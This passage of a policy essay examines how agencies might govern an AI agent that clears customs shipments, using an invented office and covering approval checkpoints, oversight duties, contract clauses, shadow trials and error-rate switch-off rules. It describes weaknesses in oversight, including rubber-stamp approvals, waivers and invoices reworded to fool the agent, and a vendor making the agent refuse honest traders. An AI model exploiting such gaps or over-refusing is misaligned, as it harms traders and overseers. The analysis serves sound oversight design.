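If the office's safeguards earn 62 of the 77 points, the score falls to 76.5:

76.5 ÷ 169 ≈ 45%, which is Level II

The agent could then clear goods without an officer. That may be reasonable if the safeguards work better than a tired officer would, but the questionnaire gives points for having safeguards and doesn't measure how many errors they catch. Departments are also instructed to choose the lowest-scoring answer when they don't know the right one. On the risk questions, a department that knows less about its agent can therefore get a lower risk score.

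The level applies to a whole system, so a Level II customs agent could clear a box of weapon parts without human approval, just as it could clear filament. The office would still need its own triggers for requiring human approval of individual shipments.

The directive covers systems that only assist an official, even when the official makes the final decision, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. A department therefore can't avoid the assessment by having someone sign each result.

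The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (November 2024) proposed that departments record human overrides and use them to find and correct problems. People would review the system's results for accuracy at Levels III and IV, and would take part in quality assurance even at the lower levels. The government amended the directive in June 2025, and its *Progress on AI in government* lists stronger testing, monitoring and senior accountability among the improvements.

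The EU AI Act gives less guidance on which decisions need approval than on what the person overseeing a high-risk system must be able to do. Under *Article 14*, the Act's rule on human oversight, the provider must supply the system so that overseers can understand its abilities and limits, monitor it for faults, interpret its output and "remain aware" of automation bias. Overseers must also be able to disregard its output or stop it. The Act sets a required number of people only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera. Two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities.

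A vendor could warn officers about automation bias in a training course, and they might still miss 80% of the agent's errors. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that ordinary compliance tests can't easily check whether oversight is effective. An inspector can confirm that a stop button exists by pressing it, but would have to run an experiment, such as planting known errors, to learn whether officers know when to use it. The Act's oversight requirements, like its other high-risk duties, probably won't cover customs clearance.

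The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees how EU institutions use personal data. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), it lists common assumptions about oversight that it considers wrong, including that automation doesn't influence human judgement, that human operators have the authority to decide, and that people and machines always work better together. In a checklist published in May, EDPS (2026) calls for more formal and robust oversight of decisions that pose a high risk to people's rights, and accepts lighter checks elsewhere.

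The checklist also covers whether operators have the authority to override or suspend the system, according to the law firm DLA Piper. The firm warns that an organisation may call the output a recommendation but treat it as the default, while giving reviewers little time or power to disagree. The Dutch data protection authority's July 2025 guidance similarly calls for manageable workloads and real authority to override, according to Digital Policy Alert. An officer with formal authority to override has little real authority if a manager complains about every delayed shipment.

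Singapore's framework is guidance, not law, but it is the only one of the three written specifically for AI agents. It acknowledges that people can't continuously oversee everything agents do at scale, and asks organisations to define which checkpoints need approval and then audit whether those approvals work. It also recommends short, clear approval requests with useful details such as the level of risk. It can be hard to keep a request short without omitting something important. The customs officer approved the weapon parts because a short summary left out their weight. A better summary would list the facts that most often reveal a false declaration, even when the agent rates them unimportant.

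IMDA suggests refusing an action by default when no human is available to approve it. The customs office would then hold a shipment if the officer didn't respond in time. Otherwise, shipments that require approval could be released automatically on busy days. Holding shipments when there are too few officers would cause delays and complaints from traders, which managers would find much harder to ignore than wrong clearances.

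## What should an agency settle before an agent starts clearing transactions?

When the invented customs office released a box of weapon parts, its managers, its vendors and its officer could each point to a choice someone else had made. The office could have avoided much of that argument by settling seven things before launch: who answers for the agent, who holds each control, what happens before an update, who owns the logs, who pays for errors, how staff would take the work back, and what error rate would stop the agent. An agency has the most bargaining power then, because the vendor still wants the contract and the agency's officers can still do the work.

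US agencies now have a standard contract clause that settles some of these questions. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for the whole federal government, made the clause mandatory for new purchases of language models from October 19, 2026, according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026). *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (Wiley, 2026) explains that the clause covers agents as well as chatbots and overrides any conflicting terms of service.

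### Who answers for the agent, and who controls what?

An agency should name one official responsible for each agent and let that person refuse an update or switch the agent off. Britain's child benefit checks went wrong partly because no senior official was responsible for the whole project. Under a stricter arrangement, British banks must certify each year that the people who approve a trading algorithm, or changes to one, are fit for the job.

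In the United States, the main rules are in the White House budget office's memo M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). It tells agencies to let their heads delegate accountability for accepting AI risks, so a customs agency could make a separate official accountable for each agent. The memo also requires a chief AI officer, but the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) describes those officers as "change agents and AI advocates". Someone whose job is to promote AI is badly placed to decide when to stop using it. The head of import clearance would be a better choice, because that person also answers for smuggling that customs misses.

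The contract should also list who holds each control, from the model to the off switch. A June 2026 draft of the GSA clause came close to this. It gave separate duties to the companies that train the model, host it, configure it and deliver the finished product, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). GSA dropped these four roles from the final version, which makes the main contractor responsible for the whole clause and has it pass duties on to subcontractors that handle government data.

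The final version is simpler, and the agency always knows whom to call. Nvidia had argued that obligations should fall on whoever handles the data, regardless of who built the model. But a model company that supplies its software to an integrator and never handles customs data might have no duties at all, even though its update lowered the weapon parts' score from 74 to 66. The customs office can close this gap by attaching its own list of controls to the contract.

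### Updates, logs and money

Under the GSA clause, a contractor has seven calendar days to report a material change that makes the model's output worse or weakens its safety limits. The invented office's agent makes 665,000 clearances in a week. If an update raised its error rate from 0.5% to 0.8%, it could make about 2,000 extra wrong clearances before the notice arrived:

665,000 × 0.003 ≈ 2,000

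The duty also applies only if the contractor recognises that the change is for the worse. The model company in the weapon parts case believed its new version made fewer mistakes overall, so it would have had nothing to report. The June draft also proposed at least 30 days' written notice before material changes such as switching model providers, according to Parker Poe's *General Services Administration Proposes New AI Data Safeguarding* (2026). The customs office should ask for notice before every new version and keep the old version running until the office has tested the new one with its current inspection cut-off.

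GovWin IQ's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) warns that small vendors who build on a commercial AI platform may struggle to keep up with the notices when the platform changes often. A vendor that can't delay an update or give notice of one probably shouldn't supply an agent that releases goods, but it could still supply one that answers traders' questions.

The office should list every part of the audit trail that it will own. According to Wiley, the final GSA clause leaves "technical system-level generated information" out of its definition of the model's outputs, and a vendor could argue that this covers records of the agent's tool calls. Record-keeping rules don't fully settle the matter either. The US National Archives advised in August that using AI does not automatically create a federal record and that no single approach suits every agency (Graham,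 2026, *National Archives says agencies’ AI use does not automatically create federal records*). AI that staff use for "personal convenience" is exempt from the retention rules (Will, 2026, *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says*). Releasing a shipment is unlikely to qualify for that exemption, but an agency that defines the record in advance won't have to argue about it after an error.

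The GSA clause also limits one kind of payment. If the government ends a contract because of the contractor's failings, the contractor owes at most 25% of the affected order towards the cost of shutting the system down. On the invented office's $3 million contract that is $750,000, and it doesn't cover lost duty. The office could ask the vendor to pay for errors above a promised rate. If the vendor promised 0.5% and auditors found 0.8%, a year's excess would cost

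95,000 × 365 × 0.003 × $60 ≈ $6.2 million

Few vendors would accept a bill for twice their fee, but some might agree to lose part of it. The contract should not penalise the vendor for errors caused by settings the office chose. It should penalise wrong refusals, because otherwise the vendor could protect its income by making the agent stop more honest traders.

### Trying the agent out before its answers count

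The office can test the agent on both old and new declarations. Old declarations are useful only if somebody has independently established the right answer, because a past clearance may have been an error that nobody noticed.

For new declarations, the office can run a shadow trial, in which the agent and the officers process the same files but only the officers' decisions take effect. This can reveal problems that tests on tidy old files miss, such as a database that times out on busy mornings. Experts then rework a random sample of the files without seeing either answer, so the office can estimate error rates for both the agent and the officers.

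Suppose the officers are wrong 1% of the time and the agent 0.5%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 95% level of confidence, which is where the 2.8 comes from, the experts need to rework about this many files:

2.8² × (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.005 × 0.995) ÷ 0.005² ≈ 4,700

At half an hour each, that is 2,350 hours, or about three months' work for six auditors. The shadow trial has to happen before the officers move to other jobs.

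The office must then launch the same system it tested, which Britain's tax authority failed to do with its child benefit checks. Sharing software between agencies creates a similar risk. The US Department of Homeland Security, which includes the customs agency, now tells its components to share their AI models. In *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (Wilkinson, 2026), Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, says a component could adopt a model that others had tested and reviewed for a different mission. A customs agency that borrows a model should therefore repeat the trial on its own declarations.

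No trial can show how smugglers will behave once they know an agent makes the decisions. The office could let the agent clear 1% of declarations at first and increase the share only after each round of audits.

### Can the office rely on a vendor's benchmark scores?

Vendors will probably offer their own test results. US agencies must ask language model vendors for documents that include benchmark scores for accuracy and bias, according to GovCIO's *White House Releases New Guidance Expanding Federal AI Oversight*. A benchmark is a standard set of tasks with a scoring method.

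Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*, asked whether such scores can guide governments. From seven theories of public administration, automation and related fields, they derived what a useful benchmark should do:

- test connected steps, where one step depends on the result of another
- use realistic documents, tools and constraints, in the mix that staff actually encounter
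- cover work that public bodies do, or work under similar legal demands
- report what the agent costs to run
- report whether it treats different groups fairly

The first requirement matters because errors accumulate. Suppose an agent reads the invoice, picks the tariff code, checks the licence and compares the price, with an independent 1% chance of error at each step. It will get the whole declaration right only about 96% of the time. A benchmark that covered only tariff codes would not measure this combined error rate.

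The researchers used a language model to judge more than 1,300 papers on agent benchmarks. No benchmark met every requirement. Cost appeared in 20.7% of the papers and fairness in 1.9%, and only one paper reported both. Only eight benchmarks tested connected steps of public-sector work, in fields such as courts, climate finance and logistics.

To check the language model's labels, the researchers also labelled 54 papers by hand. Their labels agreed poorly with the model's on which benchmarks tested connected steps. The model labelled benchmarks as doing so far more often than the researchers did, which makes its failure to find a complete benchmark more convincing. It labelled fewer benchmarks as relevant to the public sector than they did, so it may have missed some suitable ones. This probably doesn't change the main result, because so few papers reported both cost and fairness.

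A benchmark that met all of Rystrøm and colleagues' requirements might still not suit customs. They consider it important to know whether small changes to an input can alter an agent's decision, but they left this out of their requirements because papers define robustness in too many ways. If small changes can alter the decision, a smuggler could reword an invoice until the agent released the goods.

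### An error rate that switches the agent off

The GSA clause lets the government suspend a language model at any time. M-25-21 requires agencies to have a plan for discontinuing a high-impact system that isn't "performing at an appropriate level", and to stop using it if they can't properly reduce the risk. The customs office should define "an appropriate level" numerically before launch, because once lorries are queuing at the border, managers will find reasons to collect another month of data before stopping the system.

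Suppose auditors recheck 1,600 clearances a month, and the office decides to switch the agent off if they find 16 errors. If they recognise every error in the sample, the rule would work like this:

| True error rate | Errors expected in the sample | Chance of a switch-off that month |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 8 | About 1% |
| 1% | 16 | About 53% |
| 1.5% | 24 | About 97% |

The rule rarely stops a good agent, and it almost always catches one whose error rate has tripled. If the rate only doubles, the office has about a 78% chance of noticing within two months. A lower limit would catch the change sooner but cause more false alarms, so the office could treat 12 errors as a reason to audit more files. It should also have a separate rule for serious errors. If the agent releases one box of weapon parts, the office should stop it from clearing similar shipments until somebody finds the cause.

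The office also needs a way to clear goods after it switches the agent off. It can't keep nearly 6,000 officers in reserve, but it could first return to the last version of the agent that passed its tests. If that also failed, fixed rules could release goods from traders with a long record of clean inspections, while officers worked through the rest, starting with medicines and fresh food. As an example of a fallback, the EU's 2013 customs code lets traders use paper when customs computers temporarily fail. The office should rehearse its plan for a day each year, because an untested fallback may not work.

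M-25-21 advises agencies to keep sufficient rights to their data and to consider contract terms that prevent dependence on one vendor. Without such terms, the office might find that only the old vendor's software can read its trader records.

### Do US agencies follow the rules they already have?

M-25-21's strictest requirements, which include testing before launch, an impact assessment, continuing monitoring and human oversight, apply to "high-impact" AI. According to IAPP's *OMB memos outline government's new AI use, procurement standards*, AI is high-impact if its output is "a principal basis" for decisions with a legal or other significant effect on rights or safety, and examples include enforcing trade policies. An agent that releases goods on its own would therefore probably count as high-impact.

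However, agencies decide for themselves which systems qualify, and they have a reason to choose the lighter duties. They have given the label to only about 12% of the uses in their inventories. *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (Alder, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the federal personnel office advised that AI which supports the evaluation of job applicants probably falls outside the category. A customs agency could similarly argue that its agent only "supports" an officer, even if the officer approves nearly everything.

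An agency can also waive some of the duties. According to Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*, M-25-21 keeps the previous administration's waiver process but requires agencies to disclose each waiver publicly, so Congress and journalists can ask why an agency such as customs skipped a test.

Homeland Security has gone further with a directive that took effect in September 2026, which lets its chief AI officer waive any of the department's own AI rules, including its bans on certain uses. Bowman objected that "a rule that comes with its own off switch is not a rule", and noted that a waiver needs no independent review, public notice or end date. Waivers must be consistent with law and government-wide policy, so the budget office's disclosure requirement should still apply to high-impact systems. But the chief AI officer could remove the department's additional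 safeguards without telling the public.

In 2023, GAO found incomplete or inaccurate entries in the AI inventories of 15 of 20 agencies. That was before M-25-21, which gave agencies until April 2026 to bring their high-impact systems into compliance. But PYMNTS more recently found that fewer than a third of agencies have a framework for overseeing agents, which suggests that many are still far from compliance.

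The budget office's rules on buying AI focus on other problems. A companion memo, M-25-22, tells agencies to buy "effective and trustworthy" AI quickly and at a reasonable cost, according to MeriTalk. OMB's later memo, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), required agencies to add contract terms against ideological bias by March 2026, and lets their staff report outputs that break those principles. A language model without ideological bias can still put filament under the wrong tariff code. The memo expires after two years unless the budget office extends it, but an agent may stay in use much longer.

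### What does a customs licence add?

US customs already requires a licence for much of the work that importers' agents do. In January 2026 it applied this rule to AI in ruling H350722, which concerned a foreign online platform without a broker's licence. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *CBP Clarifies Limits for Importer Services Tech Platforms* describes what customs decided:

| What the platform did | Could it do this without a licence? |
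|---|---|
| Connected importers with licensed brokers | Yes, if it stayed out of their agreements |
| Used AI to suggest tariff codes of up to six digits | Yes, as general information |
| Used AI to suggest eight or ten digits to importers whose brokers filed through the platform | No |
| Scanned documents and filled in parts of the customs entry | No |
| Submitted importers' identity forms | No |

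The six-digit limit makes sense because US duty rates depend on the digits that follow. The platform may tell the filament shop roughly where its product belongs, but a licensed broker or the importer must choose the code that sets the duty. *CBP Ruling Clarifies Customs Business, Addresses AI* (Finn, 2026) adds that the tool must operate separately from broker services and carry a meaningful disclaimer.

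The principle predates AI. According to International Trade Insights, customs ruled in 2023 that an unlicensed company could not extract data from shipping documents and key it into entries. The law therefore treats software that does this work much like an unlicensed clerk.

The ruling limits what an unlicensed company may do with AI, but a licensed broker such as UPS can use the same tools and handle most of its packages without manual work. Diaz and Pirson (2026), two trade lawyers, therefore seem to go too far when they conclude from the ruling that AI cannot replace US brokers in either administrative or analytical work.

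A licence does give the broker something to lose. Customs can suspend or revoke it, impose penalties and require the broker to keep records, as CBP's *Modernization of the Customs Broker Regulations* (2022) sets out. Brokers must also exercise "responsible supervision and control" over their business, which customs judges partly by how they train staff, how often they audit the work and how many of their entries it rejects. But customs rejects only entries where it notices a problem, so a broker whose agent makes undetected errors can look careful. On most files, the licence guarantees that somebody will answer for an error if it is discovered, even though nobody may have read the declaration.

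The ruling also covers only filing, not an agent that customs itself uses to release goods. An agency could adopt the same idea by requiring the official in charge of each agent to hold a qualification in tariff work, and by withdrawing that official's authority if the audits stop.

### Would a register of agents help?

Governments already publish lists of their AI tools, but being on a list doesn't give a tool legal authority or take it away. The Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), an Australian registry proposal from Blycha and colleagues, would tie each agent to a legal person and allow it to act only while registered. Software would check each action against the machine-readable legal terms governing the agent and the law in force at that moment. Revoking the registration would end the agent's authority, which the paper calls a "legal kill switch".

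The proposal would help most when agents from different organisations deal with each other. If a broker's agent files a declaration, customs could check whom it acts for and whether that authority is still valid, and turn away unregistered agents. The proposal would add less for the customs office's own agent, because everyone already knows which office runs it.

Registration also doesn't make decisions correct. A registered agent with valid authority could still release the weapon parts if the rules required only a complete declaration. Translating law into machine-readable terms could add errors. If customs accepted only registered agents, a fault in the register could stop honest trade across the whole border. The limits Blycha and colleagues list for their design include drafting, dependence on the framework and participants outside it. They also list empirical validation as an open question.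 A government could start with brokers' agents at one port and see whether the register helps trace errors.

### The cost of waiting

Industry groups have objected to the burden of such safeguards. PSC (2026), an association of government contractors, asked GSA to phase in its clause and called it unworkable to pass some of the duties to developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download. GSA narrowed the clause after the comments, but the Alliance for Digital Innovation, another industry group, still thinks parts of it could keep technology companies out of government work (Will, 2026). If so, agencies would have fewer vendors to choose from and would depend more on each one.

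Delay can also cause wrong clearances. If the agent really is wrong half as often as the officers, every day of a shadow trial means 475 errors that it would have avoided. Over 90 days, at $60 each, that costs about $2.6 million:

475 × 90 × $60 ≈ $2.6 million

But before the trial, the office doesn't know that the agent is better. If its true error rate were 2%, it would make 1,900 wrong clearances a day where the officers made 950. If nobody measured this for a year, the additional errors would cost about $20.8 million:

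950 × 365 × $60 ≈ $20.8 million

The office can reduce the harm from waiting by starting with goods for which an error would do little damage and be easy to reverse. M-25-21 likewise calls for safeguards in proportion to the expected risk. After a few weeks of good results in the shadow trial, the agent could start clearing filament from well-known importers, while officers kept deciding everything else until the full comparison was complete.
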